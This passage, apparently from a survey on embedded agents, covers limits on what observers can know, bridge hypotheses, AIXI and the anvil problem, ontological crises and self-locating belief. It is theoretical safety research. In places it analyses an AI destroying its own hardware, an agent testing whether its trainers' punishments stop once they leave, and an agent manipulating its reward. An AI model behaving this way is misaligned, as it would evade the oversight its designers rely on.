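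More memory raises the limit on how many histories a finite agent can tell apart, but it doesn't lower the average here. A bit added to the observer is also added to the whole system, so the average remains 2ᵐ. It falls only if the observer takes over bits that were outside it, and reaches one only when no bits are left outside.

If every combination of inside and outside bits is possible, the observer's state carries no information about the outside. The observer can then make distinctions only about itself, as in the lamp example. Its memory can carry information about the lamp only if some combinations are impossible, or at least less likely than others. If the memory always copies the lamp correctly, only the states (on, 1) and (off, 0) remain, and "the lamp is on" becomes a distinction the observer can make.

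The observer can now distinguish every remaining state, even though the lamp is still outside it. This does not contradict Breuer's theorem, because the observer's own state differs between any two of them. His first premise therefore requires the model to permit two states that differ only outside the observer, which is a stronger condition than something lying outside it.

### Regularities that rule states out

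One reply to Breuer is that real observers rely on regularities, such as the laws of physics or the reliability of their instruments, which exclude most of the combinations. This can work, but the regularities must exclude a great many combinations for a finite observer to distinguish all those that remain. In the example with 10 bits inside and 20 outside, at most 1,024 of the 1.07 billion combinations can remain, or about one in a million.

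Starting with a blank memory is one way to exclude states. Suppose the observer has ten memory bits, all zero, and the ten bits outside it can have any values. The whole system, including the observer, then has 1,024 possible states. An interaction copies each outside bit into the memory by flipping the corresponding memory bit whenever the outside bit is 1. There are still 1,024 possible states, but each now has a different memory, so the observer's state determines the state of the whole system.

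If the memory could start in any state, the observer would learn nothing from the same interaction. A final memory bit of 1 might come from an outside bit of 1 and an initial memory bit of 0, or from an outside bit of 0 and an initial memory bit of 1. More generally, reversible laws never turn two different states into the same one, so if all 2²⁰ combinations are possible before a reversible interaction, all of them are possible afterwards.

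An observer that relies on a blank memory can't confirm from its final record that the memory was blank. If it fails to copy the state of a lit lamp, its record is the same as for a dark lamp, as with the broken light sensor. If the model includes such failures, different states of the whole system can again leave the observer in the same state, so the theorem applies to them. An observer can therefore know the exact state of a system that contains it if certain failures don't occur, but it can't establish from its present state that they didn't.

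### Records of the past

Breuer's theorem concerns present states, but a finite observer also can't record the exact state of the whole system a moment ago, including its own, if every earlier state was possible. An observer of n bits in a system with m other bits has only 2ⁿ possible records for 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ earlier states, so each record again leaves 2ᵐ possibilities on average. In a 30-bit system, a 10-bit observer can record the earlier state of ten bits, possibly including some of its own, but not of all thirty.

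Counting states does not rule out that an infinite observer could record the exact earlier state of the whole system, including its own. Suppose the observer's state and the outside state are both numbers between 0 and 1. An interaction gives the observer a new number whose decimal digits alternate between those of the two old numbers, so that 0.27… and 0.94… become 0.2974…. The new number determines both old ones exactly, but the observer needs unlimited precision to store it.

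If the outside number then changes at random, the observer knows the exact past state of the whole but not its present state. If the number stays fixed, the observer knows the present state as well. This is again consistent with the theorem, because the interaction leaves only states in which the record matches the outside number.

### When coarse distinctions are enough

Most tasks require far less information than the exact state of everything. A thermostat needs one bit to record whether the room is below 20 degrees, however many molecules the room contains. Breuer's argument allows an observer with n bits to record any outside quantity with at most 2ⁿ values. The theorem shows that an observer cannot distinguish some states of the whole system from each other, but it doesn't identify any fact about the outside that every observer must miss.

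The laws of motion may limit an observer further. *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2025) constructs an essentially classical world in which agents are physical systems like any others. An agent's knowledge has to be in its "manifest" variables, which are half of its coordinates. For example, a pointer's position may be manifest while its momentum is not. The agent therefore cannot even tell all its own states apart, which the 2010 paper assumes an observer can do.

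Fankhauser and colleagues prove that such an agent can learn two quantities together only if their Poisson bracket is zero. The Poisson bracket is an operation from classical mechanics that combines two quantities. It is 1 for a particle's position and momentum, and 0 for two different positions or for quantities of different particles. Every motion their theory permits preserves these brackets.

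Suppose an agent has two pointers with positions A and B, and tries to learn a particle's position q and momentum p. If the interaction changed A to A + q and B to B + p, the agent could subtract the old pointer positions to find q and p. But permitted motions preserve Poisson brackets, and the bracket of A and B is 0 while the bracket of A + q and B + p is 1, so no permitted motion makes both changes. Subtracting the first pointer's momentum from the second reading would make the bracket 0 again, but that momentum is not manifest, so the agent could not correct the reading for it to find p.

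The agent can still learn either q or p exactly, but not both at once, however many pointers it has. Breuer's argument, by contrast, would apply under any laws, as long as two permitted states of the whole system contain the same observer state.

### An observer that examines itself

Breuer's theorem does not limit what an observer can know about itself, because the σ-algebra generated by R contains every event about the observer's own state. Diagonal arguments, which go back to Georg Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than members, concern the observer itself and would apply even if nothing existed outside it.

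*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) represents observation by a function o(s, m), the "yes" or "no" answer that an observer in state m gives about a system in state s. A property is classical if the system's state always determines whether the system has it. An observer in state m observes a classical property perfectly if it answers "yes" whenever the system has the property and "no" whenever it doesn't. The answer must be right for every state s, because otherwise a detector stuck on "yes" would count as perfect whenever the property was present.

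Aerts then lets the observer examine itself, or an identical system in the same state. In an example with four states, every state has a partner that always gives the opposite answer.

| Observer's state | States about which it answers "yes" | Its answer about its own state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | yes |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | no |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | yes |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | yes |

Only state 2 has the property "answers 'no' about its own state". To observe this property perfectly, the observer would need a state that answers "yes" about state 2 alone, and there is none. No other choice of answers would help, because a state m that observed the property perfectly would answer "yes" about itself exactly when it had the property, that is, when it answered "no" about itself, which is impossible.

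Svozil gives a general form of this argument, following the mathematician Noson Yanovsky. It works for any set of possible answers that has a "diagonal switch", a function δ that replaces each answer with a different one. No state of the observer can then give the answer δ(o(s, s)) about every state s, because it would give the wrong answer about itself. In the four-state example, counting also shows that most properties can't be observed, since there are sixteen sets of states and each of the four states can observe only one. The diagonal argument identifies a specific property that can't be observed, and it also works for infinitely many states.

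Aerts considers a more interesting property, that of perfectly observing some property a. He argues that an observer with this property cannot perfectly observe that it has it. His proof assumes that a state m could do this and considers m's partner, which gives the opposite answers. But he then interprets the partner's "no" as though m had given it, when it means what "yes" would mean from m.

An observer with two states is a counterexample to the claim. In state 1 it answers "yes" only about state 1, and in state 2 it answers "yes" only about state 2. If a is the property of being in state 1, then the observer observes a perfectly only in state 1. "Observes a perfectly" is therefore the same property as a, so in state 1 the observer perfectly observes that too.

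Aerts's broader conclusion, that an observer cannot perfectly observe all of its own classical properties, still follows from the simpler diagonal argument if every set of observer states counts as a property. But the properties it cannot perfectly observe may be uninteresting. For the two-state observer, they are the property that both states have and the property that neither has.

Even a property that escapes in this way belongs to the σ-algebra generated by R. In the four-state example, the observer's state determines whether it is in state 2. But the observer has no single state that would answer this question correctly about every system it might examine. Aerts also allows that a second observer could check the first, although the same problem would arise for the second.

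### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) uses one diagonal argument to cover observation, prediction and memory. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics permit. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, and the conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Both depend on the history because the device and any scientist who uses it are part of the universe.

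A device weakly infers a function Γ if, for every value γ of Γ, there is a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, Y is 1 exactly when Γ = γ. To weakly infer whether a lamp is on or off, a device needs one setup where Y is always the correct answer to "Is it on?" and another where Y is always the correct answer to "Is it off?"

Wolpert requires correct answers to all such questions because a scientist who has observed something could give them on request. He contrasts this with a scientist who watches an encrypted video of a falling tree and can't decode it. The video correlates with the fall, but the scientist hasn't observed the fall. His definition therefore excludes cases like the encrypted bit, which an agent could "know" by correlation alone.

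No device can infer its own conclusion, Y, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. To do so, it would have to correctly answer the question "Is your answer no?" A setup that guaranteed a correct answer would make Y equal 1 exactly when Y equals −1, which is impossible in any history.

The question can also be about the future. Suppose a computer in a deterministic and reversible universe displays "yes" or "no" at noon. Let H be the set of all states at one o'clock that follow from a "yes" at noon, and ask the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when the computer displays "no", so no programming can guarantee a correct display, even if someone programs the right answer into the computer.

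Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the whole future. The limitation matters because anyone who sees "no" on the display knows that the universe will be outside H. The computer fails only at stating this in the required form.

A second display that always shows the opposite of the first would show the correct answer to the question, but it could not do the same for the corresponding question about itself. The light sensor's self-test had a similar problem.

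### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert extends the result to pairs of devices. He calls two devices "distinguishable" if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. The term describes the independence of their setups and is unrelated to σ-algebras. He proves that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other.

Suppose two distinguishable devices could each infer the other's answer. The first device would have a setup x₁ with which it correctly answers "Is the other's answer yes?", so Y₁ = Y₂ whenever X₁ = x₁. The second would have a setup x₂ with which it correctly answers "Is the other's answer no?", so Y₂ = −Y₁ whenever X₂ = x₂. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

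Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each location, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is a row and its conclusion is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup is a column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two spins agree everywhere in one row and disagree everywhere in another. In that case, every column crosses both rows and so contains at least one location where the spins agree and one where they disagree, which means the yellow device cannot infer the purple one.

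If the devices are not independent, they can infer each other. Suppose a single switch with two positions, "same" and "opposite", sets up both devices. The first device's conclusion is 1 or −1 at random. The second device's conclusion equals the first's when the switch is at "same" and has the opposite sign when the switch is at "opposite". Each device can then answer both questions about the other, but setting up either one also sets up the other in the same way.

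Wolpert's limit holds even against the replies that work against Breuer. Time plays no part in Wolpert's definitions, so a device that records the past faces the same limit as one that predicts. The device's own answer is a single bit, so there is no coarser question to ask. But the limit applies to particular questions, and a user can often avoid them. Wolpert also shows that if there are at least three possible histories, every function with at least two values has some device that infers it.

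That positive result is modest, because the definition allows a device's setup to make its answer true. A device asked whether the lamp is on could switch it on and answer "yes". This also strengthens the impossibility results, since even devices allowed to interfere with the world in this way cannot infer their own conclusions.

Wolpert compares his results to a "non-quantum mechanical 'uncertainty principle'". *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) attributes the actual uncertainty principle to self-reference, which it says makes the outcomes of some measurements undecidable. The model of Fankhauser and colleagues weakens the case for this explanation. Its agents cannot learn position and momentum together, but this limit comes from the laws of motion and involves no self-referential question.

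## Hypotheses about how sensor data arise from physics

An embedded agent's sensor map depends on physical parts such as a lens, wiring and a memory chip. The agent has to infer the map from the same data it uses the map to interpret, and the map may change while the agent is running. A bridge hypothesis is a hypothesis about how the agent's data arise from the physical states its theory describes.

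In the essay collection *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) describes the problem of building an algorithm that generalises from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as part of the physical world. He calls such reasoning naturalised induction.

### Cai and the coloured tiles

One of the essays describes an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in rows of four. The rows so far are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where the letters stand for cyan, yellow and magenta, and Cai has to predict the next row. Cai assumes its world is a cellular automaton on a three-by-three grid of tiles, each white, grey or black. It also assumes it is the black tile in the centre, which interacts directly only with the tiles below, to the left, above and to the right.

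According to hypothesis A, each row shows these four neighbours in that order, with black appearing as cyan, white as yellow and grey as magenta. The first row then means that the tile below is black, the tiles to the left and above are white, and the tile to the right is grey. This bridge is simple, but producing the four rows requires fairly complicated rules for how the tiles change. Hypothesis B has much simpler rules for the tiles but a more complicated bridge between tiles and colours. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours. They predict different future colours, so more data may show which is better, but for now Cai's choice depends on how it weighs complexity in the physics against complexity in the bridge.

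An agent has to penalize complexity both in its physical hypotheses and in its bridges, the hypotheses that link physics to sensor data. If bridges could be arbitrarily complex, a motionless stone would explain any data, because the bridge could list the colours. If bridges had to be extremely simple, Cai would conclude that the world consists of cyan, yellow and magenta objects arranged just like its data. A designer could avoid this trade-off by building in one fixed bridge, but no designer is certain how the hardware works, and the bridge would be wrong as soon as someone replaced a sensor.

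An agent can make some distinctions without knowing the bridge. Suppose Cai knows that each colour stands for one shade and each place in the row for one neighbour, but not which for which. There are 3! = 6 ways to match colours with shades and 4! = 24 ways to match places with neighbours, giving 144 possible bridges. With the centre tile fixed, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible grids, and so 944,784 combinations of a grid and a bridge. "All four neighbours have the same shade" is still a distinction on this larger set, because it is true exactly when all four colours match, whatever the bridge. "The tile below is black" is no longer one, because any row is compatible with a tile of any shade below.

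### Two explanations that never disagree

A hypothesis of this kind combines a set of world states, with rules for how they change, and a sensor map from those states to readings. An agent that is unsure which hypothesis is correct can put them all into one larger set of states. Each state in the larger set specifies a hypothesis and one of its world states, and that hypothesis's sensor map gives the reading.

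Suppose an agent receives alternating 1s and 0s, starting with either. In pair A, a lamp alternates between on and off, and the sensor gives 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. In pair B, the lamp is always lit, and the sensor alternates between a normal mode, in which it gives 1 for a lit lamp, and an inverted mode, in which it gives 0. The agent weights each pair by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of bits needed to describe it. The lengths below are made up for the example.

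| Pair | Bits for the lamp | Bits for the sensor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: changing lamp, fixed sensor | 3 | 1 | 2⁻⁴ = 1/16 |
| B: fixed lamp, changing sensor | 1 | 4 | 2⁻⁵ = 1/32 |

The joined set has four starting states: (A, lit), (A, dark), (B, normal) and (B, inverted). The states (A, lit) and (B, normal) give the same readings forever, and so do (A, dark) and (B, inverted). The sensor's σ-algebra therefore has two atoms, and neither "pair A is correct" nor "the lamp is lit" belongs to it, however many readings the agent remembers.

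If the two pairs are the only candidates and each gives its two starting states equal probability, A has probability 2/3 before the first reading. After a thousand readings its probability is still 2/3, because each reading is as likely under one pair as under the other. In another descriptive language, the changing sensor might need only two bits instead of four. B would then have weight 1/8 and probability 2/3. Data can never correct for the choice of language here, but they could with Cai's two hypotheses, because those make different predictions.

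A second sensor would help, but perhaps not decisively. Suppose a thermometer beside the lamp alternates between "warm" and "cool". Pair A explains this with a fixed thermometer, which adds one bit to its description. Pair B needs a thermometer that also changes its mode, which adds four bits if the agent cannot describe both changes together. The totals are now 5 and 9 bits, so the odds in favour of A rise from 2:1 to 16:1. A physical explanation that accounts for many sensors at once gains weight over one that needs a separate adjustment for each, but only if the prior penalises the adjustments.

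### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

An agent that wants only to predict its readings can ignore the choice between A and B. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, predicts data without making such a choice. It considers every program that a universal computer can run, gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, and discards a program as soon as its output conflicts with the data. It then predicts the next symbol by averaging the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights. If the data come from a computable source whose shortest description has K bits, the total expected squared error over all time is at most K ln 2, or about 69 for a source of 100 bits. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will produce more output.

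AIXI uses this kind of prediction to choose actions. Each of its programs takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts, each consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI chooses the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs that become inconsistent with the agent's history, and calls it more a theory than an algorithm.

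Each program can contain its own sensor map. A program might simulate a room and then calculate the picture from a tilted camera, so AIXI can learn that its camera is tilted. The last step, however, is the same in every program, because the program's output is always what the agent perceives. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, calls this a "bridge axiom" because no evidence can change it. He argues that it makes AIXI Cartesian, since AIXI's hypotheses describe a device that sends percepts to an agent outside the device.

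AIXI can learn about a cracked lens because the crack changes its percepts. Damage to its memory is harder to represent. When AIXI calculates the value of a plan, it assumes that each later action will be the best one given the complete history. The calculation ignores the possibility that damage could erase half of that history or change the rule for choosing actions. A program can imitate such damage only from the outside, for example by simulating a world in which the agent's outputs stop reaching its motors.

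AIXI also cannot represent itself exactly. Its hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour cannot be approximated this way. A world that contains a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's hypotheses, as Meulemans and colleagues point out.

### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI controls a robot and is considering whether to drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. The computer has never been destroyed, so all of AIXI's data come from times when it worked. Two programs fit these data equally well, but one keeps producing percepts after the anvil falls and the other stops. Bensinger argues that the second program is always longer, because it needs an extra instruction to stop, which does nothing to explain the data so far.

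If the difference is 20 bits, the odds against stopping are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Suppose AIXI expects 1,000 units of reward over the rest of its life and one extra unit for trying the experiment. The risk of stopping reduces the expected reward by only about 0.001, so AIXI drops the anvil.

A defender of AIXI can reply that one of its programs simulates the whole physical world, finds the computer in it and reads off the computer's data. This program would correctly predict that the anvil crushes the computer. It might also stop producing output without any special instruction, if it is written to wait for the simulated computer's next signal and that signal never comes. Bensinger's claim that stopping always requires extra bits therefore does not hold for every way of writing the program.

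But other programs simulate the same physics and read off the data differently. One might report the voltage at a fixed place in the simulated world once a second, even after the computer is gone. Another might switch to a different camera. All of them predict the same percepts up to the impact, so their weights depend only on the lengths of the programs, as with the changing lamp and the changing sensor. The reply shows that AIXI has a hypothesis in which its data end, but not that this hypothesis has much weight.

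One reader of Bensinger's essay objected that small children would also fatally injure themselves if nobody watched them. Bensinger answered by separating mistakes that come from too little data, which any learner makes, from mistakes that come from a biased prior, which AIXI was supposed to avoid. Another reader imagined an AIXI that runs on several computers in different places and shares their data. If one computer is destroyed, AIXI loses its observations and actions in that place, and it can learn to protect the others. This reply works for partial damage, but an agent cannot collect examples of losing its last computer.

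Bensinger also considers training AIXI with small punishments whenever it approaches a danger. AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers punish, but the trainers may not recognise every danger. AIXI might also notice that the punishments stop when the trainers leave, and then go to the edge of a cliff to test this.

His own proposal gives high prior weight to simple physical worlds joined to the agent's data by simple bridges. In some states of such a world, the agent's computer no longer exists, and the sensor map can be undefined there. An agent that has seen anvils crush other computers could apply the same physics to its own and predict that its data would end. It would need an extra rule to predict that the data continue anyway. If that rule took 20 bits to specify, the million-to-one odds would now favour the data stopping. Bensinger acknowledges that the proposal is still informal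 and that nobody has shown that such a prior gives better results. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a later, much more formal attempt at naturalised induction.

### Death as missing probability

The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. If an environment produces a next percept with probability 0.9, the agent dies at that step with probability 0.1. This fits the definition of an agent as a rule that needs a percept before it can act again.

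They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero at every step. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, but here it can, because the steps after death keep their reward of zero. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 each or die at once. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5, so the agent chooses to die.

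AIXI does not know which environment it is in, and its only evidence about its risk of death is that it has survived so far. Suppose it initially considers two environments equally likely. Both produce percepts in the same proportions, but the risky one ends with probability 0.1 at each step and the safe one never ends. No percept can favour the risky environment over the safe one, because only the agent's death would do that. If the agent is in the risky environment and still alive after 20 steps, it assigns that environment a probability of 0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 11 per cent. It therefore estimates its chance of dying at the next step as about 1 per cent, although the true chance is still 10 per cent. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that AIXI's estimate of this risk tends to zero along the history it experiences, whatever the true risk.

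The theorem concerns actions AIXI has taken. Martin and colleagues show by example that AIXI may continue to assign a high probability of death to an action it has always avoided, such as dropping the anvil. Their model therefore answers the objection that AIXI cannot represent its death at all. It does not establish whether AIXI would assign a high probability of death to the right actions, because nothing in the model connects missing percepts with the destruction of a particular computer.

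### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious way to make AIXI less Cartesian is to let its hypotheses explain the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the alternating sequence of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown process. Predicting the agent's actions can then increase a hypothesis's weight, whereas in ordinary AIXI it has no effect.

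Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent the agent from learning even a very simple environment. In their example, every action is 0 or 1 and every percept copies the preceding action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct copy does not converge to 1. Suppose this probability is at most 0.9 at infinitely many steps. After k of these steps, the probability it has assigned to the whole percept sequence is at most 0.9ᵏ, which tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight among its hypotheses, so the probability it assigns to the same sequence never falls below that weight.

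Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities at every step so that they add up to one improves its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, it learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for random environments, but they think it unlikely. Martin and colleagues interpret the amount by which the original probabilities fall short of one as the probability of death, so under their interpretation the rescaled agent assigns no probability to dying.

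These results are narrower than the usual complaints about AIXI, and neither theorem is about anvils or damaged sensors. The negative theorem assumes the worst possible sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. They consider an existing version of AIXI that uses a "reflective oracle" a better treatment of embedding, although it still assumes unlimited computing power.

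### Worlds that compute the agent

Soares's paper on realistic world-models separates two problems that AIXI treats as if the agent were outside its universe. In the induction problem, the agent has to infer from its data which universe contains and computes it. In the interaction problem, the agent has to achieve goals in that universe. Solomonoff gave a version of the first problem, and Hutter a version of the second, for an agent with fixed channels. A fixed channel makes a predictor easy to score, because we can compare each prediction with the next symbol. Without the channel, we first have to specify which physical events count as the agent's data, which count as its predictions, and how to score the predictor if the universe alters it halfway through.

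Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed a framework for such universes in 2012, called space-time embedded intelligence, which allows several degrees of embedding. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The machine can read, copy or overwrite these bits like any others. If an anvil sets them all to zero, that is an ordinary step of the computation, as is a repair or an upgrade.

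Orseau and Ring evaluate an agent by the history that follows when a designer starts the universe with that agent in it. If the designer has three bits to fill, there are eight possible agents. The best is the one whose history has the highest expected value according to the designer's beliefs and goals. This makes the question of which agent to build well defined without assuming that the agent survives or keeps its original program.

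The extreme version does not specify what the agent can distinguish. The designer's beliefs provide the probabilities, and the eight strings need not contain any hypotheses. By Breuer's restriction map, three bits can separate at most eight classes of world states at a single moment. But the machine may later copy the three bits elsewhere or mix them with others, and defining the agent as its initial bits does not specify which bits to examine afterward. In a less extreme version, the agent has its own tape, which the environment can write on. This specifies which bits belong to the agent, but only by fixing a boundary in advance. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the extreme version captures all the problems of embedding but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

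### Goals stated in old distinctions

When an agent revises its physical theory, its goals may refer to states that the new theory does not contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal is no longer defined. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only rewards, which are part of its percepts under every hypothesis. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

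De Blanc proposes to translate the new states into the old ones with a map φ, which gives a probability distribution over old states for each new state. The value of a new state is the expected value of the old state under that distribution. A second map translates in the other direction. He chooses the two maps together so that the two models behave as similarly as possible. Translating a state into the other model, applying an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as applying the action directly, and the sensor readings should also agree. This condition is an approximate form of bisimulation.

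He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A search program run ten times from random starting points found several solutions, and the best one gave the following translation.

| New cell | Old cell |
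|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal has value 1 in the old cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the translated goal has value 1 in the new cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The agent still goes to the right end. This goal was easy to translate because "I am at the right end" belongs to the σ-algebra that the sensor generates in both models.

By contrast, a goal of standing in the old cell 2 translates into one with value 1 in the new cell 2, about ½ in the new cell 3 and zero elsewhere. The new cell 3 is in the middle, two steps from the left end like the old cell 3 and two steps from the right end like the old cell 2, so it doesn't definitely correspond to either. The old goal was a set of states that the agent was either in or not in, but the new goal can be met to a degree.

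De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, would take too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. He also suggests that a single model could replace the two, with values given to only some of its states and the agent extending them to the rest. This would join the state sets in the same way as in the example of the lamp that switches on and off.

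That example also shows a problem with translating by structure alone. De Blanc requires the translation to ignore the names of the states and to match two models exactly if they have the same structure. Pairs A and B each have two states that alternate and give the readings 1 and 0, so the translation matches "the sensor is in normal mode" in B with "the lamp is lit" in A, and "the sensor is in inverted mode" with "the lamp is dark". Suppose an agent that wants the lamp to be lit switches from believing A to believing B. According to B the lamp is always lit, but the translated goal counts it as dark half the time, because the goal now depends on the sensor's reading instead of the lamp.

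## Telling which observer one is, and when

An agent could have the right physical theory, the right bridge hypothesis and a complete history of its world, and still not know which observer it is or what time it is. This missing information is called self-locating. A "world" here means a complete history, past and future, so self-locating information does not help determine which world is actual, and no set of worlds can represent it.

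### Two gods who know every fact

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes two gods who live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world is theirs, so for any set of worlds, they know whether the actual world is in it. But neither knows which of the two gods he is. Lewis suggests that this might happen if both saw every part of their world equally well and so could not tell where they were looking from.

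A god who already knew which possible world he lived in would still learn something by finding out that he lived on the tallest mountain, but he would not rule out any more worlds. Lewis concludes that the objects of belief are properties, which he defines as sets of possible individuals, and that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. This account also covers ordinary beliefs about the world. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

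Lewis argues that sets of worlds can't capture what each god doesn't know, even if we add another world exactly like the first except that the gods have swapped places. He accepts the extra world for the sake of argument and supposes that the gods know they don't live in it. Each god then knows which of these worlds is actual, but still doesn't know which of its two mountains he is on.

Some philosophers think self-locating ignorance is only a case of Frege's puzzle, in which a person doesn't realise that two names, such as "the morning star" and "the evening star", refer to the same thing. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information can resolve Frege's puzzle but can't resolve self-locating ignorance on its own. A reader can learn from an astronomy book that both names refer to Venus, but the two gods in David Lewis's example know every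 objective fact about their world and still don't know which god they are.

Lewis's example for time is an insomniac who lies awake all night without keeping track of the hours. The insomniac may know the whole history of his world, including that he lies awake on that date, but at 3:49 a.m. he still wonders what time it is.

### Distinctions between centred worlds

A centred world is a world with a marked observer and time. Lewis takes the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who marked a point in space and time. Lewis says that to adapt decision theory, we need only assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds.

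His example shows why a decision may require this. Two people with amnesia are lost, one in a library at Stanford and the other in the Widener library. The way out is down at Stanford and up at Widener. One of them, Lingens, has read enough to know all this, but he doesn't know which of the two he is. Each person can go up or down, so there are four kinds of world, but Lingens has eight possibilities to consider because he could be either person in each. If both go down, only the one at Stanford gets out, so the same world is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Widener.

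The sensor-generated σ-algebra needs the same change. Suppose world 1 contains two copies of a robot, one in a red room and one in a blue room, while world 2 contains a single copy in a red room. Each copy sees only the colour of its own room. The earlier construction starts with a function that assigns one reading to each world. No such function exists here, because world 1 has two readings.

Treating the set {red, blue} as the reading of world 1 would give a function, but it would imply that a robot can tell there are two copies, although no copy sees both rooms. Treating world 1 as a noisy source that gives red half the time would not work either, because a noisy sensor can give a different reading next time, whereas the copy in the red room will keep seeing red. Using one half would also assume that a robot is equally likely to be either copy.

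Each centred world, however, has exactly one reading. If we ignore time, there are three centred worlds: the red-room copy in world 1, the blue-room copy in world 1, and the only copy in world 2. The preimage of "red" contains two of these, and the preimage of "blue" contains one. The σ-algebra therefore contains four sets, including "my room is red". "There are two copies" is not a distinction, because a robot that sees red could be in either world, though one that sees blue knows it is in world 1.

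An ordinary event is a set of worlds, and it becomes the set of all centred worlds located in those worlds. This set contains either every centre of a world or none, so it can't separate two observers in the same world. The two gods share one world, which has two centres. If their readings are identical, the σ-algebra on the centred worlds contains only the empty set and the whole space. It doesn't contain "I am on the tallest mountain", although the gods can make every distinction between worlds. An agent that knows its world can identify itself if only one centre in that world has its reading.

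### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/3, while others defend 1/2. Both sides can agree on what she can distinguish. There are two histories and three centred worlds in which she is awake, and her sensors give the same reading in all three. The σ-algebra her sensors generate contains only the empty set and the whole space, so she can't tell how the coin landed or what day it is.

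*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) analyses the Sleeping Beauty problem using interpreted systems. Each point in such a system is a history paired with a time, and Halpern compares these points to centred worlds. He formalises both answers to the problem as rules for turning probabilities of histories into probabilities of moments.

The history rule, which Halpern developed with Mark Tuttle, assigns probabilities to histories. Beauty conditions on the set of histories that contain a moment she might now be in. Both histories contain a waking, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2. The tails history also has probability 1/2, but the rule does not divide this between Monday and Tuesday. "It is Monday" therefore has no probability unless we also assume that the two days are equally likely.

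The moment rule, which generalises Elga's answer, uses the space of moments. It assigns the full probability of a history to each moment in that history that Beauty might be in, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. All three moments start with 1/2, so each ends with 1/3.

| Moment | History rule | History rule with equal days | Moment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
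| Tails, Monday | none of its own | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | none of its own | 1/4 | 1/3 |

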